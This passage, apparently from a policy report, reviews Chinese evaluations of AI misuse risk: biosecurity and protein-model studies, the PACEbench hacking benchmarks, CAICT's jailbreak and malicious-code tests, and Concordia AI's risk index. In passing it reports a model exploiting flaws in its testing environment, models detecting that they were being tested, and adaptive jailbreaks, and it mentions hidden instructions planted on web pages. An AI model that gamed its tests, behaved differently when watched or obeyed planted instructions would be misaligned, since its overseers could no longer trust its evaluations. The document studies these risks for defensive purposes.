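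The Beijing team gave every model tools, so its results also cannot show how much the tools contributed. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of how models design mutations, compared models with and without tools. Its combined risk score rose from 0.359 when models answered once without tools to 0.475 when they could use tools over several rounds. Weaker models tended to gain more, and two models scored slightly lower.

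The conclusion that screening has a systemic weakness goes somewhat beyond a test of one program. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs whose makers had recently strengthened them against AI-designed sequences. Two performed robustly without further changes, and upgrades improved the others. Horvitz works at Microsoft and examined different cases, so his results do not refute the Beijing ones, but they suggest that software updates can fix at least some of the weaknesses. He also thinks screening needs new approaches as AI improves.

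The Beijing team's own recommendations go beyond screening:

- Developers should test for high-risk biological abilities before they release a model.
- Operators of agents should control permissions and watch for danger throughout a task, since a check on the first request may miss what happens later.
- Screening services should get better at recognising AI-assisted designs and share information while protecting customers' privacy.
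- Governments, developers and life scientists should agree on a common framework.

The advice about agents is the most distinctive, because most of the refusal tests described above involve one request and one answer, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps that each look harmless. *AI Language Models Enable Biosecurity Risks by Lowering DNA Synthesis Barriers*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists the study as an AI hazard, the monitor's category for plausible future harm. An AI system wrote the entry, so the entry publicizes the study more than it adds evidence for the findings.

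### Making protein models safer

Biological misuse could involve protein language models as well as chatbots. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and can propose new sequences. Medical researchers use them to look for drugs and enzymes, but the same models could propose a toxin even if the user never typed a request that sounds harmful.

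AI Safety in China describes two Chinese projects on this problem from 2025. In one, researchers at Zhejiang University developed knowledge-guided preference optimisation, a training method that makes a model less likely to output harmful proteins. They built a database, called a knowledge graph, that links harmful and safe proteins through their biological properties, and the method uses those links in training. In tests on ProtGPT2, Progen2 and InstructProtein, the method made the models safer and preserved their useful abilities.

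A method like this has an advantage over a filter because users who download the model also get the safer version. But a skilled user might undo its effects with further training, as people already do with chatbots' refusals. The database may also be of little use for proteins unlike any it contains.

The second project, SafeProtein, measured how well existing protein models resist misuse. It involved Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Zhejiang University, together with Stanford and Princeton. The team assembled 429 toxins and viral proteins that experiments had confirmed were harmful, then tested whether models such as ESM3 and DPLM2 would reproduce them despite their safeguards. Attempts succeeded up to 70% of the time.

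This is good evidence that the safeguards are weak, but poorer evidence of uplift. The protein sequences are already published, so a model that recreates one gives an attacker little that a database search would not. The greater worry is a new protein with similar effects, which a benchmark of known proteins cannot test for directly.

Peking University researchers addressed that problem more directly in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (August 2026). They point out that ordinary safety tests cannot tell whether a string of amino acids from a chatbot is a possible toxin or nonsense. A model that agrees to a harmful request but then produces gibberish fails a refusal test, although it has helped nobody.

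Their test, SPIKE-Bench, consists of 631 requests in seven categories and puts each answer through three checks:

1. Did the model comply?
2. Is the sequence biologically plausible?
3. Does software predict that the protein would be toxic?

The team combines the results into a Functional Harmfulness Rate. This is a better measure than refusal alone because it separates whether a model complies from whether it is able to help, which the Shanghai formula combines. The last check still relies on a computer prediction, so a high rate would show that a model produces suspicious sequences, but not that they work. The researchers also released BioSafe-Guard, a classifier that they found substantially reduces the predicted risk while letting legitimate requests through.

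Another Peking University benchmark, from 2025, has more than 550,000 tasks on laboratory protocols, according to BestHub's *From Reasoning to Physical Execution*. All ten models tested understood protocols well at a basic level but did much worse at correcting errors that required calculation or logical inference, which fits DeepSeek-R1's weak result on BioLP-Bench. The models also did badly on safety tasks, but those tasks test whether a model avoids unsafe actions, which seems to have more to do with laboratory accidents than with deliberate misuse.

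### What a novice would gain

Chinese researchers have measured what models know, what they refuse, what they can design and, in the Beijing study, whether a plan works in the laboratory. No Chinese team appears to have published a trial measuring how much AI improves people's performance on biological or chemical tasks. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, examines how far biosecurity tests in general are from estimating real-world risk, so the problem is not limited to China.

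Automation could eventually make the novice's lack of practical skill less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) warns in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such laboratories could lower barriers to dangerous work as well as useful research. He also notes that people still had to build AutoDNA, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures. The scientists demonstrated it only on DNA and related molecules, not on living cells or animals, and did not measure how much it would help a novice.

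A shortage of volunteers is unlikely to explain the lack of human trials, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory recruited 8,913 people to talk with AI models for the persuasion section of the July 2025 report. A biological trial would be slower and more expensive because each participant would need supervision, laboratory space and a harmless task that still resembles the dangerous one.

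## Controlled tests of cyberattack capability and refusal

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its usefulness to a bioterrorist. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so researchers can build a small isolated network and let the model attack it, without needing a laboratory or a harmless substitute for a dangerous material. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models this way since 2025. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has mostly tested whether models refuse requests for attack code.

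In 2025, the laboratory found that models were not yet a serious cyber threat, while CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards.

### Hacking puzzles and the yellow line

Chen and colleagues' cyber tests, published in July 2025, began with CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each of the 18 models received only the essential facts about the task and had one run at each challenge, in which it could submit up to three answers.

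DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 of the 40 challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini solved nine each. Llama-3.1-8b solved none, although it had scored 83% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge on which the best models scored about 95%. CyberMetric alone would therefore have greatly overstated what this model could do. Reasoning made more difference than knowledge. Qwen-3-32b solved two challenges with its reasoning mode off and seven with it on.

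All but two of the challenges that models solved had taken the fastest human competitors under 11 minutes. The other two had taken 42 and 132 minutes. The models also rarely recovered from mistakes, since 83 of their 90 correct solutions came with the first answer they submitted.

A second test had 15 tasks and was meant to resemble a real attack more closely. Nine tasks each involved one known flaw on one machine, and three involved several machines. One required a chain of break-ins, and two placed a firewall in the way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 41.7%. The report's scoring weights imply that it solved six of the nine single-machine tasks and one of the three with several machines, and got past the firewall that the testers had deliberately misconfigured. No model completed the chain or got past the properly configured firewall.

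Chen and colleagues then proposed a yellow line for each test. They expressed it as a "safety score", which is simply 1 minus the success rate:

- CyBench: a safety score below 0.6, so a model crosses the line by solving more than 40% of the challenges.
- The 15-task test: a safety score below 0.5, so a model crosses the line by scoring more than 50%.

No model crossed either line. This safety score is not comparable to the one in CAICT's 2024 benchmark, because it measures only a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks, while CAICT's score counted refusals as successes.

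Three points weaken the finding that no model crossed the line. The laboratory based its lines on the results, although its own framework sets thresholds before analysis. It also wrote that it could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow lines, and it advised developers to strengthen protections on models near those lines. It did not test malware generation or advanced social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the finding applies mainly to breaking into machines.

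### From one machine to a defended network

The 15-task test was an early version of PACEbench. Liu, Huang and colleagues at the Shanghai laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a fuller version, with 32 tasks, in *PACEbench* (October 2025). They criticize ordinary capture-the-flag challenges for a "presumption of guilt": the model starts with the information that its target machine has a flaw. A real intruder usually has to find out which machines are worth attacking.

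The tasks come in four kinds:

- Single machine (17 tasks). The model has to exploit one known flaw. Where the researchers had figures for human practitioners on a Chinese training platform, between 30% and 87% had succeeded.
- Several machines (7 tasks). The model doesn't know how many machines have flaws, and in two of the tasks some are fully updated and secure.
- Chain (5 tasks). The model must break into one machine to reach the next.
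- Defended machine (3 tasks). The flaw itself is simple, but an up-to-date firewall filters all traffic to the machine.

Each model had five tries at every task. The overall score weights the four parts as follows:

Overall = 0.2 × single + 0.3 × several + 0.3 × chain + 0.2 × defended

| Model | Single | Several | Chain | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.241 |
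| GPT-5-mini | 0.353 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.185 |
| o4-mini | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.118 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini's four component scores give an overall score of 0.244, which would put it narrowly first, but its published overall score is 0.185. The published score would be correct if 0.316 were its score for several machines and its chain score were about 0.067, so someone probably misplaced a figure.

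The models generally did worse as the tasks became more realistic. Several models could exploit a particular flaw on a standalone machine, but none exploited it when that machine was part of a group. The chain scores include credit for partial progress. In one chain, for example, agents broke into the outermost machine but got no further into the network.

Liu and colleagues concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". They gave particular weight to the scores of zero on the defended tasks, which they took as evidence that models had not crossed a safety red line. Those tasks were very hard, however, because the firewalls had no publicly known weaknesses and a model had to discover a new one. A criminal could avoid this problem by choosing one of the many victims with poor defences.

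The choice of models also limits the conclusion. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the cheaper versions perform almost as well on cybersecurity tasks, which may be true, but their result covers only mid-priced models.

A model's capability score also depends on the agent software used with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% higher with PACEagent, which the researchers built, than with an existing system called CAI. PACEagent divides an attack into phases and can use more specialised tools. An attacker with better software could therefore achieve more with the same model.

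### When refusal looks like inability

DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on PACEbench in October, three months after leading on CyBench. It responded extremely slowly during the October tests. Liu and colleagues suggested that the company providing access may have had technical trouble or limited the number of requests, or that the model's safeguards may have detected and obstructed the attack. They could not determine which explanation was correct and treated the score as an outlier.

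Testers also encountered refusals elsewhere. GPT-5 and GPT-4o occasionally rejected requests and returned empty plans, while testers were able to finish with models from other companies. This makes developers harder to compare, since a more cautious model may look less capable.

The open-weight models were also at a disadvantage because they could process less text at once. Qwen3-32B was limited to 32,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and the DeepSeek models to 64,000, compared with between 128,000 and a million for the others. The open-weight models often stopped because the record of a long attack exceeded their limits.

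A low score may mean that a model lacks skill, that it refused, or that it ran out of memory. The difference matters for policy because retraining can remove refusals from an open-weight model, and the next version may have a larger memory. To measure capability properly, testers would need a version of each model that does not refuse, which developers can provide more easily than outsiders can.

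### The February 2026 update

In version 1.5 of its report, the Shanghai laboratory added 17 scenarios to its original 15. The resulting 32 tasks have the same structure as those in the October paper. The laboratory published scores for ten newer models.

| Model | Open weights | Single | Several | Chain | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
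| GPT-5.2 | No | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | No | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | No | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Yes | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Yes | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Yes | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
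| Grok-4 | No | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The best score rose from 0.241 in October to 0.335. The real improvement was probably larger, because the laboratory's account of its method says that it used CAI, the weaker agent software. With CAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored only about 0.15 in October. (The update's conclusion credits PACEagent instead, but that passage also refers to seven models and seems to come from the October paper.)

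The open-weight models improved more. The best of them scored 0.024 in October and 0.166 in February, when GLM-4.7 narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this gain may come from larger working memories.

According to the text, no model succeeded at any of the defended tasks, but the table lists a score of 0.333 each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1, which is what a model would get for passing one of the three firewalls. The overall scores include those points.

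The table is probably more reliable than the surrounding discussion, much of which repeats the July 2025 report almost word for word, including details of an older test. If the table is right, the change is important, because Liu and colleagues had written that success against any of the firewalls would mark "a critical leap in capability". But MiniMax-M2.1 did poorly with several machines and made no progress on the chains, so it would be surprising if it had found a new weakness in a firewall. A scoring error is possible, and the laboratory should clarify what happened.

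All ten models scored below the July yellow line of 50%. But the test had become harder, which made the same line more lenient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 41.7% on the 15-task version to 24.1% on the 32-task version. If the laboratory had lowered the line in proportion, to about 29%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have crossed it. One model's scores are a rough basis for this adjustment, but a threshold needs some adjustment whenever the test changes.

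The laboratory summarised its earlier CyBench results but did not publish scores for the newer models, so the update does not show whether any of them had passed the 40% line.

### Agents that repair software

In version 1.5, the laboratory also tested whether the skills used in an attack could help defenders. A "red team" AI agent attacked a web application and wrote a report on any flaw it exploited. A "blue team" agent received the report and the application's source code, then wrote a repair. The system restarted the application and checked whether the repair worked. The laboratory ran this cycle five times, using models that included GPT-5.2, Qwen3-max and Gemini 3 Pro.

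A repair counted as a success only if the attack then failed and the application still worked, since an agent can stop any attack by switching the application off. The success rate reached 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated instead of competing, up to 60% of cases ended with a broken service. The competing agents broke no services and used at least 18% fewer tokens.

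These results are encouraging for defenders, but the red team could take at most 30 turns, and a more persistent or skilled attacker might have defeated some of the repairs. Defenders also have to install a repair before it protects anyone, a step the experiment did not need to consider.

### How coding models responded to malicious requests

CAICT ran its best-known misuse test in July 2025. The test covered 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. CAICT published the full results that November, in the same report that ranked AI risks by priority.

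The tests covered three kinds of work, which AI Safety in China lists as text-to-code, code-to-code and code-to-text. In text-to-code, the model writes a program from a user's description in ordinary language. In code-to-code, it rewrites existing code, and in code-to-text, it explains code in words. CAICT judged code-to-text the least open to misuse.

It gave each model one of four ratings:

| Rating | Models |
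|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Neither newsletter gives the boundaries between these levels or the weight of each test. The assessment covered malfunctions, such as invented facts and faulty code, as well as misuse, so a model could receive a worse rating partly because it is unreliable. The ratings therefore do not establish that 11 of the 15 models are dangerous in the hands of a criminal.

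The percentages are more informative:

| Result | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| 32.7% produced working attack code | Attempts by non-experts in the text-to-code tests |
| 9.5% could cause real harm without changes | Outputs in the text-to-code tests |
| Below 40% rejected | Requests using advanced techniques to get past a model's refusals |
| 53.7% resisted | Malicious rewriting tasks in the code-to-code tests |

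The 9.5% figure is ambiguous. AI Safety in China gives it as a share "of outputs", which probably means all outputs in the text-to-code tests. In that case, about three in ten of the working attack programs were ready to use and the rest needed some adaptation. If CAICT instead meant 9.5% of the working programs, the result would be much less alarming, because only about 3% of all outputs would have been ready to use.

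The term "non-experts" is also unclear. The newsletter does not describe any recruited volunteers, so CAICT may have used requests like those a non-expert would write. The newsletter does not mention a comparison with people who had a search engine but no AI model. Without one, the 32.7% does not measure uplift, because beginners can already find some working attack code online. How dangerous the result is also depends on the quality of the code, since a crude program that any virus scanner would catch may count as working.

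The models complied with nearly half of the malicious rewriting tasks and more than 60% of the requests designed to defeat their refusals. These are poor results for models that anyone can download and then retrain to refuse even less. Most of the published results do not name the model, so a company choosing among these models probably could not tell which ones to avoid.

CAICT found a similar weakness in a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. According to ChinAI, the model's rate of harmful content rose by 200%, or tripled, under attacks meant to induce harmful answers. The newsletter doesn't give the starting rate, so it is unclear how serious the increase was.

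### A broader benchmark with few results

CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The first version had tested whether a model produces harmful content, withstands deliberate attempts to manipulate it and is safe in ordinary applications. Concordia AI reports three additions:

- Frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.
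- Safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport.
- The safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

The additions fill gaps in CAICT's testing. The results it published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than it had planned in 2024. Agents also need different tests from chatbots, because an agent can cause harm by carrying out a task even if everything it writes looks harmless.

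The first results support that distinction. For the first quarter of 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on personal devices such as phones. The agents rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI gives no percentages, so these results cannot be compared with those for the coding models.

CAICT scheduled its next tests for June and July 2026 and invited companies to register. ChinAI lists coding models, AI smartphones and automated agent tests among the categories. CAICT does not appear to have published any results on misuse in dangerous domains since then. Registration may be part of the reason, because a company has little to gain from a certificate that shows its model helping with weapons.

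### Why both 2025 conclusions can be true

The Shanghai laboratory's PACEbench requires an agent to find a target, break in and sometimes continue through a network, while CAICT asked a model only for a piece of code. A model can write working malware on request and still be unable to carry out a complete intrusion. The July Shanghai report did not test malware generation.

A model that complies with about half of the malicious requests it receives has inadequate safeguards, even if the code it writes would do little damage. Weak safeguards matter less while a model is incapable, but they become a serious problem when its abilities improve.

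PACEbench probably understates the danger from attackers who work alongside a model. Its scores don't count what a person could do with the model's help, yet a criminal with some experience could choose the target and move between machines without the model, using it only to write code. CAICT's test is closer to this case, but it has no comparison with attackers working without a model, so it doesn't show how much time or skill the model saves them.

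Capability tests and refusal tests are also relevant to different attackers. Refusals may stop an amateur, but once a skilled team has retrained an open-weight model to stop refusing, only the model's capability limits what the team can do. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect mostly well-resourced attackers to misuse them. Many more people can run and retrain smaller coding models.

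### What newer models have overtaken

The conclusion that AI cannot complete a long attack, which the Shanghai laboratory repeated in February 2026, is clearly out of date. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that by the end of April, a second frontier model had completed a 32-step simulated attack from start to finish in a British government test, succeeding in two of ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported rapid progress on a simulated company network the month before, but had also found the models' attacks fairly easy to detect.

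The laboratory's own February scores also cast doubt on the claim that no model can get past up-to-date defences. In the update, GLM-4.7 scored half as much as the best closed model, which contradicted the October finding that open-weight models were almost useless for realistic attacks. TC260's September 2026 framework expressed much more concern about AI-assisted attacks than the PACEbench paper had.

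Realistic conditions still made attacks harder in February, as they had in PACEbench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.590 on single machines, 0.370 with several machines and 0.133 on attack chains.

CAICT's refusal rates are from mid-2025 and may be higher or lower than those of the models Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI have released since. But the 15 models it tested were open, so people who downloaded them can keep using them.

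## Concordia AI's repeated measurements of model risk

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT each tested one group of models at one point in time, and newer models soon made the results outdated. Concordia AI has tried to solve this problem by repeating its measurements. In late 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which scores models from around the world for their potential to cause serious harm.

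Chinese developers publish little of this information. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives figures from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had results by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count also gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, so it may overstate the gap for the most important models.

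### What the platform measures

The platform began with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia's quarterly reports began with the third quarter of 2025. The report for the first quarter of 2026 came out on 29 May, about two months after the quarter ended.

The reports cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia gives a model a capability score, which is higher for more dangerous abilities, and a safety score, which is higher for better behaviour. Both scores come from existing benchmarks, several of which the Shanghai laboratory also used. The table lists the main benchmarks and what Concordia found in its first report.

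| Benchmark | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag challenges | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
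| LAB-Bench, cloning | Planning molecular cloning | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, sequences | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, humans 79 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biological requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench, biology | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
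| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Slight rise, with little difference between models |
| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusing harmful chemical requests | 30% of models refused more than 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

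A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. MASK is part of the loss-of-control score because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions to the people supervising it.

### How one number combines two

The Risk Index combines the two scores. It goes up when a model becomes more capable of harm and down when its safeguards improve. A simple formula, which is not Concordia's own, shows the effect:

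- Risk = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

One hypothetical model, Cedar, is very good at biology and has strong safeguards. Another, Maple, is weaker at biology and has poor safeguards.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 80 | 90 | 80 × 0.1 | 8 |
| Maple | 50 | 30 | 50 × 0.7 | 35 |

Maple's risk score is more than four times Cedar's, although Cedar has far more knowledge of biology. This ranking makes sense if people can only use the models as released, because Maple often helps with harmful requests and Cedar rarely does. But if somebody retrained both models to accept every request, their safety scores would fall to zero. Cedar's risk score would then be 80 and Maple's 50, so Cedar would be the more dangerous model.

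### Record scores in the first report

Concordia's first report found that the highest Risk Index had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. It concluded that the risks of frontier models had risen sharply.

These percentages come from a cumulative maximum, the highest score that any model has reached so far. It cannot fall, and a single careless release can raise it even while every other developer improves. It is a reasonable measure of misuse risk because an attacker can choose the most dangerous model available, but it does not show that the typical model became more dangerous.

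The results for model families show how much developers differ:

- OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stable, low scores in all four areas.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, and then their scores fell.
- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control.

GPT and Claude models have dangerous abilities, but their safeguards keep their risk scores low. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of the four models that beat human experts on BioLP-Bench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two that beat them at cloning. GPT and Claude were the only families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, also gives a Claude model, Opus 4.5, the lowest score on the organisation's own risk index.

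The fall in the scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax is probably also due to safeguards, since developers rarely release a new model that knows less than the old one. Such safeguards help when people use the newest versions through an official service. They do less to limit misuse of open-weight models, because an attacker can still download an earlier version from when the scores peaked.

Concordia found that open-weight and proprietary models had broadly similar capability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly proprietary. In biology, however, open-weight models scored notably lower. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. They therefore made up most of Concordia's "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

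In Concordia's first report, the best CyBench score for the third quarter was 40.0, at the yellow line that the Shanghai laboratory had set in July. The two organisations may have given models different tools and numbers of attempts, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, the laboratory's finding that no model had crossed the line was probably nearly out of date when it was published.

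Concordia also found more models above the expert level in biology than the laboratory had, partly because it included newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Better safeguards by early 2026

The report for the first quarter of 2026 was more encouraging about misuse. AI Safety in China announced it under the headline "Frontier AI Risk Trends Are Splitting Apart" and said that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

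One possible reason for the split is that misuse gives developers a fairly clear target. They can collect harmful requests and train a model to decline them. It is harder to list every situation in which a model might deceive its operators or resist a shutdown.

Later evidence on one Chinese developer fits the trend in misuse. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is separate from the quarterly reports and examines a single model in more depth. It found that the model was substantially safer than its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

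But the same assessment found that models with good safety scores can still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to a model's responses, safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. A model that normally scored 90 could score between 25 and 50 under attack. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

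### Version 2.0 and a severalfold rise

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August, AI Safety in China published an update headlined "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The headline does not identify the models or the threshold, which may not be one of the red or yellow lines in the framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai laboratory.

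The severalfold rise is much larger than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report, and it came less than three months after Concordia reported that misuse safeguards were improving. Both findings can be true if capability grew much faster than safety, but the old benchmarks left little room for such growth.

The simple formula shows why. If a model's safety score improved from 60 to 70 and its risk score still tripled, the factor for weak safeguards would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, so its capability score would have to quadruple, for example from 20 to 80. In 2025 the best models already scored 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, 91.7 on CyberSecEval2 and 40.0 on CyBench. None of these scores could quadruple on a scale that ends at 100.

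Version 2.0 therefore probably includes harder tests or a different scale, which probably explains some of the increase. Harder tests would be an improvement, since a benchmark can no longer measure progress when every leading model scores 90. But the old and new figures would then not be comparable, and it would be wrong to plot them as one line.

Scoring the same older models under both versions would separate the effect of the new method from real changes between models. If a 2025 model scored 10 under version 1 and 30 under version 2.0, the new method would account for the tripling, because the model had not changed. Any difference between its version 2.0 score and a newer model's would reflect a real change.

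Some of the rise is surely real, at least in cyber offence, given how well the best models were doing in British simulated attacks by April 2026. But not every model has made the same progress. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which is newer than version 2.0 of the platform, could help users find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

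### Public questions and private ones

Because the benchmarks in the first report are public, their questions can end up in the data that developers use to train models. A model that has memorised the answers to biology questions can look more dangerous than it is, and training on the exact requests in a refusal test can make a model look safer than it is.

For this reason, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an American counterpart to Concordia's platform, uses private benchmarks that the company writes itself. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check whether the questions are sensible, as they can with a public benchmark.

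Gray Swan also reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, which is easier to interpret than an index. For requests about biological weapons, that chance is 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would give about a 72% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider might close the account first, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly small risks accumulate.

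In the DeepSeek assessment, Concordia AI checked for contamination (test questions that had leaked into the training data) and read the test records to look for unintended shortcuts. The model sometimes searched directly for answers or tried to exploit flaws in the testing environment, but few of these attempts amounted to an actual shortcut. Such checks make an assessment more trustworthy, but they take more work per model than running a benchmark, and a platform that follows 15 developers has many models to check.

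### What an interface hides

An outside tester usually has to reach a proprietary model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets customers' software send requests to it. Using APIs lets a monitoring project compare many companies' models without asking any of them for special access.

It also makes refusal hard to distinguish from inability, as the Shanghai researchers found with DeepSeek-R1 on PACEbench. This is a particular problem for a Risk Index, because a refusal during a capability test can also lower the capability score, in which case the safeguards would reduce the index twice.

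Concordia AI dealt with part of this problem in the DeepSeek assessment by testing the model with and without guardrails and searching the records for refusals during capability tasks. It still did all of the testing through an API, without access to the model's inner workings. Testers also often found signs that the model had detected that it was being tested, especially on two loss-of-control benchmarks, and Concordia advises caution about those results.

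DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. By Concordia's account, the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good conditions, and the published criticisms suggest that Concordia used its freedom. But an organisation that scores companies in public and also sells them assessments has some reason to stay on good terms with them. The assessment compared DeepSeek's model with one from Z.AI, which co-wrote Concordia's framework for open-weight models in the same month.

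### Safeguards that users can remove

The most serious weakness of a combined index is that an open-weight model's low score, like Cedar's, depends on safeguards that users can remove. Two models with the same index may therefore pose very different risks if only one is open-weight.

Tse and colleagues, most of whom work at Concordia, accept this point, which is one reason they want a lower capability threshold for open weights. They add that safeguards can also weaken unintentionally, since retraining a model on harmless data can erode its refusals. A business that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions might make it less safe without noticing.

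An index could reflect this by giving open-weight models only partial credit for safety. If Cedar and Maple were both open and received half credit, the simple formula would give Cedar 80 × (1 − 0.45), or 44, and Maple 50 × (1 − 0.15), or 42.5. Cedar would move from far below Maple to slightly above it. How much credit to give is a matter of judgement, and it may be close to zero if the potential misuser is a skilled team that can retrain the model.

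The Risk Pareto Frontier avoids some of this judgement because it keeps capability and safety separate. Cedar and Maple would both be on it, since Cedar is more capable and Maple is less safe. A third model with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 20 would push Maple off the frontier, because it would be more capable and less safe than Maple, but Cedar would stay. With separate scores, a reader worried about downloadable models could ignore safety and look only at capability.

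The risk from a model in use also depends on its safeguards. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was less capable of harm than the best proprietary and open-weight models in every area tested, but warned that its weaker protection against jailbreaks could still create risks, especially without external guardrails.

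## What incidents and open-weight releases have shown

Concordia AI's scores estimate what people could do with a model. By 2026, Chinese officials and researchers could also study real cases: security flaws in a popular agent, a break-in by AI agents in the United States, and the release of several powerful models that anyone could download.

### The OpenClaw warnings

The year's first official warnings concerned OpenClaw, an agent that spread quickly in China. On 5 February, the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database flagged "relatively high security risks" in certain versions, according to Concordia AI. In mid-March, CNCERT, the cyber emergency team, warned of malicious plugins, hidden instructions on web pages, known flaws in some versions, and the possibility that the agent could misunderstand its user.

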